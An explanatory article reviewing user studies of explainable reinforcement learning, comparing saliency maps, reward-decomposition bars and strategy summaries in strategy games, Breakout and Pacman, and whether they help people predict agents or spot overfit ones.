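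In its first decision, the agent destroyed an enemy fort and gained 121 points, 21 for damaging it and 100 for destroying it. The choice is often harder, because a big fort may be worth more points than a small one but also does more damage to the tank, which may then not survive to score on later maps.

Participants were split into four groups of about 31 people, which saw either no explanation, saliency maps, reward bars, or both maps and bars. Each session began with a 20-minute tutorial, which described the maps as showing where the AI's "eyeballs" fall. At each of the 14 decision points, participants first saw only the game, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and gave a reason. They then saw what the agent did and their group's explanation, if any.

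Nobody saw a map of a decision before predicting it, so the maps could help only if people learned something general from earlier decisions. In the Pacman study, by contrast, the maps showed the moments leading up to the move that participants had to predict.

### How reward bars work

A Q-value combines everything an agent expects into one number. If attacking the big fort has a Q-value of 95 and attacking the small fort has 60, a viewer can see which the agent prefers but not why. *Reward decomposition* splits each Q-value by type of reward:

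Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the reward types c.

Reward bars plot these parts. Anderson and colleagues' game has six types of reward, each with its own neural network, and the agent chooses the action with the largest total. The invented numbers below show how the bars can explain a choice.

| Expected future reward | Attack big fort | Attack small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy forts damaged | +60 | +40 |
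| Enemy forts destroyed | +65 | +90 |
| Friendly forts damaged | −10 | −25 |
| Friendly forts destroyed | −5 | −15 |
| Towns and cities damaged | −10 | −20 |
| Towns and cities destroyed | −5 | −10 |
| Total | 95 | 60 |

The agent expects slightly more points from enemies at the small fort, 130 against 125 at the big fort. It still prefers the big fort because it expects to lose only 30 points there through harm to friends and towns, compared with 70 at the small fort.

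It may seem odd that attacking an enemy fort should lead to penalties for harming friends. The trained agent never attacked a friend if it had another option. The penalties come from the way it learned. After each action, the training method, called SARSA, updates every part of the Q-value:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [R_c(s, a) + γ Q_c(s′, a′)].

Here R_c is the reward of type c just received, α is the learning rate, and s′ and a′ are the next state and the next action. During training, the agent sometimes acts at random to explore, and a′ can be one of these random actions. The estimates therefore describe an agent that sometimes attacks its friends by mistake.

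To estimate roughly how much this can matter, suppose that one action in ten is random during training, two of the four objects are always friendly, and hitting a friend costs 100 points. The agent then hits a friend in 5% of its decisions, an expected loss of 5 points per decision. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, the expected loss over all future decisions is 5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 points. Exploration stops after training, so the bars would show a loss of about 45 points for an agent that will never hit a friend again.

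Anderson and colleagues call this the agent's "paranoia", and it can also affect the agent's choices. The longer the agent predicts it will survive, the more of these imaginary penalties it predicts, so it can favour an attack that shortens its life.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, describe a way to avoid the problem by always using the action with the highest total Q-value as a′, even if the agent took a random one. They prove that each part of the Q-value converges to the correct value for the best policy when the values are stored in a table. They also warn that exploring less would not fix SARSA's bars, because an agent must try the actions it rejects to estimate their values accurately.

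### Five maps for every bar

The saliency maps in this game show five properties of the objects: health, size, whether an object is a tank, whether it is a city or a fort, and whether it is a friend or an enemy. To compute a value, the software changes one property of one object and measures how far a bar moves:

Δ = |Q_c(changed state) − Q_c(original state)|.

For the size map, the software turns a big fort into a small one. If this lowers "enemy forts damaged" from 60 to 45, the fort has a value of 15 on that map. The software can also turn an enemy into a friend, turn a city into a fort, or remove a tank. For health, it tries 30% more and 30% less and keeps the larger of the two resulting changes.

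Changing whole properties avoids some problems of blurring, because the altered scene still consists of ordinary game objects. The researchers scaled brightness using the largest values from 16,855 games, so the same colour on maps of the same kind means the same size of effect at every decision point. But the formula discards the sign of the effect, so a bright fort on the health map does not show whether the agent prefers strong or weak targets.

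Four actions and six reward types give 24bars, and each bar has five maps, so a single decision has 120 maps. The group with maps alone saw one row of five maps, for the action the agent had chosen. The group with both explanations could consult four rows. Any difference between these groups could therefore come from the extra maps as well as the bars.

### What people wrote about the agent

After the last decision, participants described the agent's method in their own words. The researchers scored the answers with a list of 18 codes. Four basic ideas were worth 25 points each: the agent acts consistently, it maximises its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. More detailed observations added 5 or 10 points. Most mistakes subtracted 5, but saying that the agent tried to preserve its own tank subtracted 15. Six researchers, two of whom had designed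 the agent, wrote the first version of the list. Two researchers, one of them a designer of the agent, later coded a fifth of the answers independently and reached 90.2% agreement. Changing the weights of the smaller items hardly affected the comparison between groups.

People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen none (p = .005). The published variance table implies a gap of about 23 points. Neither explanation alone significantly improved scores over seeing none.

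Anderson and colleagues then compared everyone who had seen a given explanation with everyone who had not. The difference was significant for reward bars (p = .012) but not for saliency maps (p = .086), though the researchers describe the result for maps as marginal. These results correspond to advantages of roughly 0.46 standard deviations for the bars and 0.31 for the maps. The study did not test whether the bars were better than the maps, and a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

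The scoring may also have favoured the bars. A chart of expected points makes it nearly explicit that the agent maximises its score, an answer worth 25 points. The maps could most directly help people notice that the agent considers size and health, but participants earned points for this only if they said which sizes and health levels it preferred.

The two explanations seemed to draw participants' attention to different aspects of the agent. The table shows four observations the researchers singled out. The last column is calculated here from their counts. It gives the probability of a split at least this favourable to the explanation if the explanation had no effect and half of the participants had seen it.

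| Observation | People who made it | Of these, had seen | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent maximises its score | 46 | Bars: 36 | Under 0.01% |
| It considers future rewards | 13 | Bars: 9 | 13% |
| It expects penalties that will not come | 8 | Bars: 8 | 0.4% |
| It behaves differently when close to death | 15 | Maps: 10 | 15% |

There is good evidence that reward bars helped people notice the agent's aim and its unfounded expectation of penalties. The evidence that saliency maps helped people notice its suicidal attacks is much weaker. The agent tended to make these attacks at the end of a game, when its health was low. One participant with maps wrote that it would "throw itself to wherever it thinks it will deal the most damage". Ten of the 15 people who mentioned such behaviour had seen maps, but a split like that is not unusual by chance, especially when researchers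 pick out four of 18 codes because they look interesting.

The relationship between strategy-game experience and scores also differed by group. Among people given no explanation, those with more experience tended to describe the agent better (a correlation of 0.44). The correlation was 0.31 with maps, −0.02 with bars and −0.19 with both. The groups are small, so these figures are uncertain, but they fit the idea that viewers need to draw more on their own knowledge of the game to interpret a saliency map.

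### When predictions failed

How accurately people predicted the agent's next target varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved over the session. At four of the 14 decision points, at least 75% of the people who saw no explanation were right, which left little room for explanations to improve accuracy. At several others, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.

Some of these difficult cases involved an enemy tank attacking a friendly city. Most people expected the agent to defend the city, and one participant with maps wrote that "you need to save your territory first". The agent attacked something else. It ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy, which is consistent with its reward types, as none covers damage to an enemy tank. For the worst of these cases, the paper reports that 77% of participants were wrong, but also that only 19 were right,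 which would mean 85% were wrong. About two thirds of those 19 had seen reward bars. The bars let people compare how many points the agent expected from each target, whereas the maps did not show that saving the city was worth so little to the agent.

In other cases the agent faced several similar enemies and attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest. For one of these decisions, everyone who saw only the bars predicted incorrectly. A few people who saw both the bars and the maps predicted correctly, and one reasoned that the agent would choose a target that gave it enough benefit while preserving its own health. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these people had learned from the maps how much the tank's health mattered, but the group that saw both explanations still did no better than guessing.

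The reasons participants gave for their predictions show that they made little use of the maps. The table gives the average number of decisions, out of 14, for which participants gave each kind of reason.

| Group | Current state of the game | An earlier explanation | What the next explanation would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 11.6 | – | – |
| Saliency maps | 11.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Reward bars | 9.1 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
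| Both | 10.4 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

People with bars often imagined the next chart, for example by asking which attack would have the tallest bar for damage. People with maps reasoned almost as if they had no maps. People with both could have imagined either display, but 91% of the explanations they imagined involved only the bars. The coding may understate the influence of the maps, because someone who mentioned a small fort with low health could have learned from a map that size and health matter. Imagining the bars did not reliably improve predictions.

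### Too much to read

At three decision points, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with none predicted best. At one of these points, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. A participant without explanations predicted that the agent would choose this enemy because it had the least health. A participant with both explanations tried to combine several of the agent's general tendencies, including concern for its own health and a preference for healthier enemies, and chose the wrong target because the agent departed from those tendencies in this case.

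Reading both explanations also took a long time. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. The group given both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. The researchers estimated how long this group would need by adding the extra time for maps and the extra time for bars to the time taken with no explanation. The group took longer than this estimate at every decision point. This does not prove that combining two kinds of explanation is inherently slow, because the group also had four times as many rows of maps to read.

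The journal version reports workload scores from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate demands such as mental effort and time pressure. Among those who received an explanation, people with reward bars reported more mental demand than people with maps alone (p = .007). People with both also felt more time pressure than expected from the separate effects of maps and bars (p = .015 in a one-sided test). However, the group with maps alone had only five maps to look at and seldom referred to them.

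Explanations can also reduce workload. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that adding explanations lowered mental demand and effort for people working on optimisation tasks, though those participants did not have to interpret an agent's maps and bars together. Anderson and colleagues recommend showing explanations on demand, so that people can ignore them when a decision is easy.

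### Beyond one small game

The two experiments give little reason to expect that saliency maps generally help people predict an agent's behaviour, although they may help in particular situations. The maps probably help people describe the behaviour slightly better, but this benefit appeared mostly when the maps were combined with reward bars. It is unclear how much of the combined benefit came from the maps, because the study had no group with reward bars and a single row of maps.

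The strategy game was in some ways an easy test. It had four actions, its objects stood still, and participants had several minutes to study each decision, whereas viewers of an Atari video have a fraction of a second per frame. The number of bars and maps also grows with the number of actions and reward types. Juozapaitis and colleagues propose showing only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages of the chosen action. In the invented example above, the big fort's one disadvantage is 25 points, and its two largest advantages, 20 and 15, together outweigh it, so a viewer could read three bars instead of twelve. Someone still has to divide the rewards into types that people understand.

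In other respects, the game may have made the maps look less useful than they could be. Participants saw one agent make 14 decisions, and the researchers chose a mix that included several surprising ones. Participants also had to predict each decision before seeing its map, whereas an operator might be able to consult the map while the agent is deciding.

Later work by Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, supports the value of reward bars in other environments. Participants ranked agents' priorities, such as speed against staying in the right-hand lane. Bars improved their answers in a driving game with 127 participants and in Pacman with 159. The researchers acknowledge that the bars may have suited this task too well, since they show the agent's priorities almost directly. People with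 bars saw still images, while those without saw videos, so the format may also have contributed to the difference. The study did not include saliency maps.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether saliency maps help people identify an agent's goal. They trained Ms. Pacman agents with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing lives as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people recruited online to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of one decision. With saliency maps, participants were right 22.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong, and the agent trying to lose lives was most often mistaken for the one eating dots. Participants identified 53.0% of the goals when they instead saw a video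 of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. The video showed several of the steps that a reader of a saliency map has to imagine.

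## Do the maps help people tell a better agent from a worse one?

A person can choose the better of two agents by noticing one important difference between them, without having to predict either one's next move. In a 2018 survey by Greydanus and colleagues, saliency maps seemed to help people notice such a difference. In a larger experiment published in 2021, Huber and colleagues found no significant benefit, but their agents differed in less obvious ways.

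### An agent that reads the answer off the screen

Greydanus and colleagues wanted to know whether maps could expose an overfit agent, one that scores well by relying on an accidental cue, so they built such agents. For each frame of the game, they took the action to which a strong "expert" agent gave the highest probability. They marked this action at the top of the frame with "hint pixels", lighting only the position assigned to it. They then trained a new network to predict the expert's action from the marked frame. The network could do this by predicting the ball's path or just by using the hint.

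A control agent was trained the same way, except that its hint pixels had random values. Those pixels couldn't help it predict the expert's action, so it had to rely on the ball, the paddle and the bricks. Both agents learned by copying an expert, not by reinforcement.

The researchers did this in three games and stopped training after 3 million frames, when every agent's average score was at or above the human baseline. They could not tell the overfit agents from the control agents by watching them play, but the maps differed clearly in all three games.

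The control agent was therefore "better" only in that it was more robust. An agent that depends on the hints should fail without them, although the paper does not report a test of this.

### What 31 students concluded

The researchers then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. They describe the students as non-experts but do not report what the students studied or whether any had taken an AI course. The students watched videos of one overfit agent and one control agent playing Breakout, then watched the same videos with maps. After each pair of videos, they answered multiple-choice questions, including which agent had the more robust strategy. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

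| More robust agent | Plain videos | Videos with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 11 (35.5%) | 18 (58.1%) |
| Overfit agent | 15 (48.4%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

Students who explained their answers generally wrote that they had switched to the control agent after seeing that the other agent attended mainly to "the green dots" (the hint pixels).

The survey also asked what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. After watching the plain videos, 21 students thought the overfit agent used the ball. With maps, 21 said it used the hint pixels. Some still chose the ball, which the map also highlighted in some frames. For the control agent, the number choosing the ball fell from 13 to 10, probably because the map showed the agent responding to the paddle and the bricks as well.

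Twenty-one students named the hint pixels, but only 18 named the control agent as more robust. At least three students therefore noticed that the overfit agent depended on the hint pixels but did not conclude that it was less robust. To see this dependence as a weakness, a viewer has to realise that the pixels are not part of Breakout and might be missing elsewhere.

The paper doesn't test whether the change in answers is significant, and a proper test would require knowing how many students switched in each direction. The control agent gained seven votes overall. That gain would be significant if seven students switched to it and none switched away (p = .016), but not if nine switched to it and two switched away (p = .065). Even with the maps, the 18 to 8 vote is only borderline evidence that the students did better than guessing (p = .08).

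A bigger problem is that everyone saw the plain videos first, and no separate group watched the plain videos twice. Some students may have changed their answers because they had a second look, or because being asked again suggested that their first answer was wrong. The comments about green dots make it likely that the maps caused at least some of the switches, but the survey cannot show how many.

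The cue was also conspicuous. It stayed in one place at the edge of the screen, away from the action, and had no role in the game. An accidental cue in a real application could be much harder to spot, such as a shadow, a camera angle, or an object that the agent should partly rely on anyway. The survey tested one pair of agents in one game, so it gives little idea of how well people would detect a subtler flaw.

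### Choosing moments for a strategy summary

Huber and colleagues tested saliency maps together with *strategy summaries*, short videos made of selected moments of an agent's play. An agent may play for hours, and most of that play can be routine. In their example, a clip of a self-driving car on an empty motorway shows little about what the car will do when another car cuts in.

Their method, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, looks for moments when the choice of action matters most. The original version measured the importance of a state by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values:

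I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

This had worked in a simpler Pacman game with four actions. The Atari version has nine, including diagonals, and some of them overlap. In many places "left" and "up-left" have the same effect, so an agent can learn to ignore one of them. Two of the three agents in the study were clearly biased against certain actions. An action that an agent has rarely tried may have an arbitrarily low Q-value, which makes the gap to the worst action meaningless. The researchers therefore used the gap between the best and second-best actions:

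I(s) = max Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a).

The invented values below show the difference.

| Moment | Best | Second-best | Worst | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosts close in, one way out | 300 | 60 | 40 | 260 | 240 |
| Quiet corridor, one action never properly learned | 210 | 208 | −50 | 260 | 2 |

The original measure rates both moments as equally important, whereas the new one rates the escape higher. But the new measure can also be wrong when actions overlap. If "up" and "up-left" both led out of the trap and the agent had learned both, their Q-values might be 300 and 299. With a gap of only 1, the summary would probably leave out a moment the game depended on. Septon and colleagues later used the same measure for Pacman agents with nine actions.

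The "DIV" stands for diversity. Without it, a summary could show five versions of the same escape. Huber and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of play by each agent, sorted the states by importance and worked down the list, skipping any state too similar to one already in the summary. They measured similarity by comparing the states' pixels. They compared 1,000 randomly chosen states with one another and set the cut-off at the value that marked the closest 3% of pairs.

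Each summary showed five moments, separated by black screens, with ten states of context before and after each moment. At four frames per state and 30 frames per second, each moment lasted about three seconds, for a total of about 14 seconds of play per agent.

### Three Pacman agents

The three agents had the same kind of network and trained for 5 million steps each, but they had different rewards. The *regular agent* learned from the game's normal score. The *power pill agent* received a reward only for eating power pills. The *fear-ghosts agent* learned from the normal score but lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

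The researchers recruited 133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. An earlier version of the paper by Huber and colleagues gives 134, which matches the 402 answers that both versions report for questions each person answered three times. Participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada and had a record of approved work on the site. The study did not exclude people with AI training, and 19 participants had taken an AI course or did AI research. Most of the others who reported any experience of AI knew it from the media.

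The researchers split participants into four groups of 33 or 34. Two groups saw random moments from each agent's play, and two saw moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Within each pair, one group saw saliency maps over the video and the other did not. Since a random summary can be good or bad by luck, the researchers made ten random sets and distributed them among participants. The selected moments came from a single set, so the results for those groups depend more on a few clips.

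Everyone read the rules of Pacman, played the game and passed a quiz. The groups with maps also read an explanation of the maps and passed a quiz on it. They then did two tasks:

1. For each agent, they described its strategy and picked up to three objects that mattered most to it, from a list of six: Pacman, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries.
2. For each pair of agents, they chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. The right answer was the agent with the higher average game score in the recorded play, and each correct answer earned ten cents.

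The videos hid the score. The second task measured skill at the ordinary game, so an agent that excelled at collecting power pills could still be the wrong choice.

The researchers left out people who had not watched enough of the videos, five from the first task and eleven from the second.

### Selected moments made the clearest difference

The paper reports some agent-choice results as the number correct out of three and others as a proportion. The table gives them all as proportions, where guessing would score 0.50. For the strategy descriptions, the paper gives exact average scores only for the groups that saw selected moments.

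| Video | Correct choices of agent (95% interval) | Score for picking objects | Score for describing strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 0.54 (0.45–0.64) | 1.50 | – |
| Random moments with maps | 0.65 (0.54–0.75) | 0.73 | – |
| Selected moments | 0.70 (0.61–0.78) | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Selected moments with maps | 0.71 (0.60–0.82) | 2.55 | 2.13 |

Without maps, people who saw random moments could hardly tell which agent was better. Accuracy was 0.54 with random moments and 0.70 with selected ones (p = .014), a difference of about half a question out of three. Among people with maps, the increase from 0.65 to 0.71 was not significant (p = .18). Selected moments helped people pick objects both with maps (p = .00003) and without them (p = .008).

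HIGHLIGHTS-DIV probably helped people recognise the agents' goals because it selects moments using the agent's Q-values. For an agent rewarded only for power pills, the gaps between Q-values should be largest when its next action affects whether it gets one, so the summary will tend to show the agent going after a power pill. A random clip may just show the same agent wandering through a corridor.

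In an earlier experiment that Huber and colleagues summarise, 88 participants compared three Pacman agents trained for different lengths of time. They identified the better agent more often from HIGHLIGHTS summaries than from random moments. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the moments HIGHLIGHTS selects as representative of an agent's best performance. Showing these moments could make a weak agent look more capable than it is, and the paper proposes further criteria for choosing what to show.

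Separate summaries can also make agents hard to compare. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents are likely to find the same states important. If they act alike in those states, their summaries can look similar even when one agent is much better overall.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people could tell if an update had improved an agent. The 280 participants corrected the agent's moves in a simple grid game, then judged whether the updated policy was better than the old one. Some saw both policies on the board they had just been correcting, while others saw them on a board the software chose because the policies' scores differed most there. When the update had made the agent worse across 18 test boards, people shown the same board judged correctly 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those shown the board with the largest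 difference. When the update had improved the agent, the choice of board made little difference to their judgements.

The method needs a reliable score to find the most revealing board. Anyone with such a score could compare the two averages instead, so the result is more useful as evidence about viewers than as a way to choose an agent. The study did not use saliency maps.

Even with well-chosen clips, viewers have to work out the pattern in an agent's behaviour themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model read written logs of 50 games by each agent and describe the agent's behaviour. People identified agents from these descriptions at least as well as from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos.

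### Did the maps add anything?

Huber and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding maps in any of their tests, though two results were close to significance. When the moments were random, the proportion of correct agent choices was 0.65 with maps and 0.54 without (p = .062). When the moments were selected, the score for describing strategies was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = .088).

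Both p-values are consistent with one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. Two-sided tests, which can also detect harm, would roughly double them, to about .12 and .18. The researchers ran nine tests of the maps' benefit, including tests of satisfaction. If the maps had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least two p-values below .1 would still be 23%.

The maps may have made one task harder. Among people who saw random moments, the score for picking objects was 1.50 without maps and 0.73 with them. The published p-value for an improvement is .965, so a one-sided test for harm would give about .035, and a two-sided test about .07. The decline could be chance, since Huber and colleagues had not predicted it and it did not occur with selected moments, but the evidence for it is about as strong as the evidence for the two encouraging results.

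The scoring of objects also makes the results hard to interpret. Two of the researchers who trained the agents decided in advance which objects were right. In Huber and colleagues' points table from the earlier version, "Pacman" earns a point for every agent because they considered Pacman's position the agents' main source of information. "Power pill" earns a point for the power pill agent, and "blue ghost" earns one for the other two. "Normal ghost" earns a point only for the fear-ghosts agent. Each wrong object deducts half a point or a full point.

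The highest possible total is 7. Someone who picked three objects at random for each agent would average −0.25, and someone who picked only "Pacman" for each agent would score 3, more than the average of any group. The groups with selected moments had therefore learned something, but their accounts of what mattered to the agents were still far from good.

The descriptions have a related problem. An independent coder sorted the ideas in them into 16 groups, such as "avoid ghosts" or "ignore cherry". An idea earned a point if it matched the researchers' own account of the agent and lost a point if it contradicted that account. Huber and colleagues found that most of the improvement with maps came from people saying that the agent focused on Pacman or its surroundings, which earned a point whichever of the three agents they were describing.

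Participants could remark that the agent drew information from Pacman's surroundings just by reporting where the green patches were. This is useful to know, because people without maps seldom recognised it. But it is true of all three agents, so it doesn't explain why one hunts ghosts and another avoids them. The total difference between the groups was 0.63 points, less than one such remark per person.

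The maps did not help participants identify what each agent was trying to achieve. The researchers had expected maps to matter more for analysing strategies than the choice of moments, but they rejected that hypothesis.

### Why participants made little use of the maps

Participants explained each answer, and most explanations were about the agent's play. In the groups with maps, fewer than one in three explanations in the first task mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer did when people chose between agents. This makes it harder to credit the maps with the increase from 0.54 to 0.65, although people can be influenced by something they do not mention.

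Some participants said the highlighting was difficult to use. One found the green area hard to see and wrote that "it needed to be bigger or more prominent". Another described "somewhat of a learning curve", and others thought the highlights had not helped. Huber and colleagues partly blame the video format, although participants could pause the videos.

They also suggest that people without AI training are not used to interpreting such maps. In pilot studies, people who knew about deep learning or reinforcement learning found the maps easier to read, while some others took widely spread attention as a sign of a good agent. One participant in the main study was unsure whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around more or one that focused on a small area. The quiz tested whether participants understood the explanation of the maps, so they could pass it without knowing which kind of map a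 good agent should have.

Results from the participants with AI training hint that experience may help people use the maps. When choosing between agents, the four who saw selected moments with maps got 10 of 12 answers right, and the four who saw random moments with maps got 9 of 12. The five who saw selected moments without maps got 8 of 15. These groups are far too small for a firm conclusion, and the researchers did not test the difference. Since the main results include these participants, any benefit of the maps for non-experts was probably slightly smaller than the table shows.

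### One false cue and three different goals

In the Breakout survey, the maps clearly showed that one agent responded strongly to the dots and the other did not. In the Pacman study, the maps of all three agents concentrated on the area around Pacman. Even a participant who read them perfectly would have learned that the agents used similar information, which is little help in deciding which one scores higher.

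Huber and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not respond to goal-related objects as a person would. An agent can be heading for a power pill while its map highlights only the corridor around it. Their argmax rule may have contributed to this by leaving out weaker influences. A map that showed more of the maze might have revealed differences between the agents, but it would also have given viewers more to follow.

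The videos also differed in how much people could learn without a map. The two Breakout agents played almost identically, so the map was the only useful evidence. The Pacman agents behaved differently, and viewers could see one chase ghosts or run from them. This fits the results of the agent choice, where maps seemed to help only when people had seen little of interest in the random moments they watched.

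*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction for counterfactual explanations, which are game images altered so that the agent would have acted differently. Earlier research had shown that such images help people detect a Space Invaders agent that cannot see one kind of object. Viewers only need to notice that this object never changes in the images while others do. To work out an agent's strategy, or choose an agent suited to a particular job, they also need to understand how it uses the objects it does see.

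The studies' designs may partly explain why their results differ. Huber and colleagues compared separate groups of about 30 people, which avoids the Breakout survey's problem with repeated questions but could easily miss a modest benefit.

The viewer's knowledge of the task also matters. Greydanus and colleagues used maps to investigate Ms. Pac-Man agents that they knew were weak. The maps showed several partly trained agents responding to the corridors that Pac-Man had cleared of dots, apparently as a substitute for tracking Pac-Man itself, but not to the ghosts. This led the researchers to examine the reward, where they found no direct penalty for being caught by a ghost. They could recognise the omission in the maps because they knew what a competent player should watch, and they knew enough about training to look for the cause in the reward. A newcomer choosing between two agents would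 have to notice that a ghost was not highlighted in a moving video and realise that this was a bad sign.

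## Does widely spread attention mean that an agent plays well?

Some participants in Huber and colleagues' pilot studies thought an agent was good because its attention was spread over different areas. They took this to mean that it was considering more information. The researchers attributed the spread to the agent not having learned yet which information was important.

The paper does not report how many people took part in the pilots, how many made this mistake, or which agent they were watching. The only other direct evidence comes from the main-study participant who was unsure whether to prefer an agent that looked around or one that focused on a small area. These remarks don't show how common the misreading is.

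The undecided participant had a point. Good agents can have broad or narrow maps, and so can bad ones.

### Why spread attention looks like skill

A driver who checks the mirrors, the pavement and the side roads seems more careful than one who stares at the car in front. Looking around takes effort and suggests that the driver knows where danger might come from.

An agent makes no effort to attend, and a region of the screen can affect its output without helping it play. Before training, a network's weights are random, so many things on the screen can shift its output slightly. Guo and colleagues found that untrained networks already responded to visually conspicuous features. Scaling each map to full brightness can make these weak responses look like strong attention to the whole screen.

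Learning a game partly means learning what to ignore. According to Guo and colleagues, reward makes the objects associated with it more salient and irrelevant objects less so. A viewer who thinks of a human player may see an agent's widely spread attention early in training as thoroughness.

### Agents in the middle of training

Greydanus and colleagues saved copies of their agents every ten million frames of training and compared their saliency maps. The early Breakout maps were unfocused. Later, the actor's map highlighted the ball and the paddle, and the critic's map highlighted the upper left of the screen, where the agent had learned to dig its tunnel.

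In Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens. The first maps again lacked focus. Half-trained agents seemed to fire upwards without aiming, and their maps highlighted the shield in front of the ship. With more training, the agents began to aim, even at the high-value enemy ship at the top of the screen. In Pong, the maps changed only slightly, highlighting the ball more.

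These examples fit Huber and colleagues' explanation. But Greydanus and colleagues judged the maps by eye and did not measure how widely the highlighting spread. They also took the frames from games played by fully trained agents. This let them compare all the copies on the same scene, but an early copy might rarely reach such a scene in its own games, so its response there may be unusually disorderly.

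The half-trained Space Invaders agent already focused its attention on something that mattered for its survival, but it still could not aim. Its example also shows that attention does not simply go from spread out to focused as an agent learns.

Researchers can be inconsistent about spread too. In the student project *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandey (2025) compared five agents in CoinRun, a platform game. The paper treats the "broader" attention of curiosity-driven agents, which earn extra reward for finding novelty, as a strength, but criticises a deep Q-network, which earned little reward, for "diffuse" attention. By the paper's own measure, however, the deep Q-network's maps covered the smallest part of the screen, 28.1%, while those of one curiosity-driven agent covered the largest, 37.6%. The two agents with the highest game rewards were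 in between, at 31.5% and 35.2%. Five agents in one game are too few to establish a pattern, but here the wording seems to have followed the agents' results more closely than the measured spread.

### Focus can be misplaced

Spread attention can be a sign of poor training, but a more focused map doesn't reliably indicate a better agent. In the Breakout survey, the overfit agent responded mainly to the hint pixels, while the robust control agent tracked the ball, the paddle and the bricks at once.

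Greydanus and colleagues studied two other agents that never reached human-level scores, and their maps focused on the wrong things. In Frostbite, the player leaps between floating platforms. The agent's map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen but not the platform where the agent was about to land. In the racing game Enduro, the agent needed to avoid a blue car, but its map highlighted the distant mountains. The researchers think the agent used the mountains to steer. Someone who did not know these games could easily take either map as evidence of concentration.

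The breadth of a map also depends on how researchers compute it. Huber and colleagues produced a broad z⁺ map and a narrow argmax map for the same Pacman agent. A viewer who associates spread with skill would think more highly of the agent after seeing the z⁺ map, while one who associates focus with skill would think more highly of it after seeing the argmax map.

All these maps measure sensitivity, so the comparison with human attention might work better for an agent that has to choose where to look. Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *CR-Eyes* to simulate human eye movements. At each step, it chooses a game action and one of 25 screen positions to look at. It sees only the area around that position and remembers the last four views.

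In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the agent's gaze resembled that of human players early in the game, and Lorenz and colleagues report that the agent identified its own submarine as the relevant object. But it scored only 20 points, or 68 when it could pause the game, compared with 156 for non-expert humans. The researchers write that it "fails to translate this knowledge into effective gameplay". In the other two games they tested, Asterix and H.E.R.O., its scores were close to those of non-experts.

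Lorenz and colleagues compared heatmaps that add up where the agent and the human players looked over time, so the heatmaps don't show the order in which they looked. In one Asterix scene, the agent's character was in the top left corner while the agent kept looking at an empty area in the middle right. The researchers warn that fundamentally different ways of looking can produce similar saliency maps.

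### Putting a number on spread

A common measure of spread is entropy. If pᵢ is the share of attention that object i receives, and the shares add up to 1, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy is zero when one object receives all the attention, and highest when every object receives the same share. Suppose a Breakout agent divides its attention equally among the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score display. Each share is 0.25, so the entropy is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. A second agent gives 85% to one object and 5% to each of the others. Its entropy is

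0.85 × 0.234 + 3 × 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.85 bits.

The second agent is clearly more focused, but the number would be the same whether the 85% went to the ball, which the agent has to hit, or to the score display, which has no effect on play.

Within limits, researchers can also change the entropy of an agent's attention without much effect on its skill, so two agents can play about equally well and have very different maps. At the AI Safety Camp research programme in 2019, Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues trained Atari agents with built-in attention layers and added a penalty for high entropy. In five of the six games they tried, they found a penalty that noticeably concentrated the agent's attention without lowering its performance. In the sixth, BeamRider, no agent learned to play well in the time allowed, with or without the penalty. The researchers expect too strong a penalty to hurt performance,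 because an agent may need to relate objects that are far apart.

*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared three simulated driving agents that had the same network design and training data but different rewards. The agents had nearly equal results but large differences in attention. The table shows how much of each agent's built-in attention went to the planned route.

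| What the reward covers | Driving accuracy | Attention to the route |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, leaving the road, red lights | 96.7% | 7.1% |
| The above, plus following the route | 97.3% | 33.5% |
| All of the above, plus keeping a safe distance, speed and comfort | 97.4% | 16.4% |

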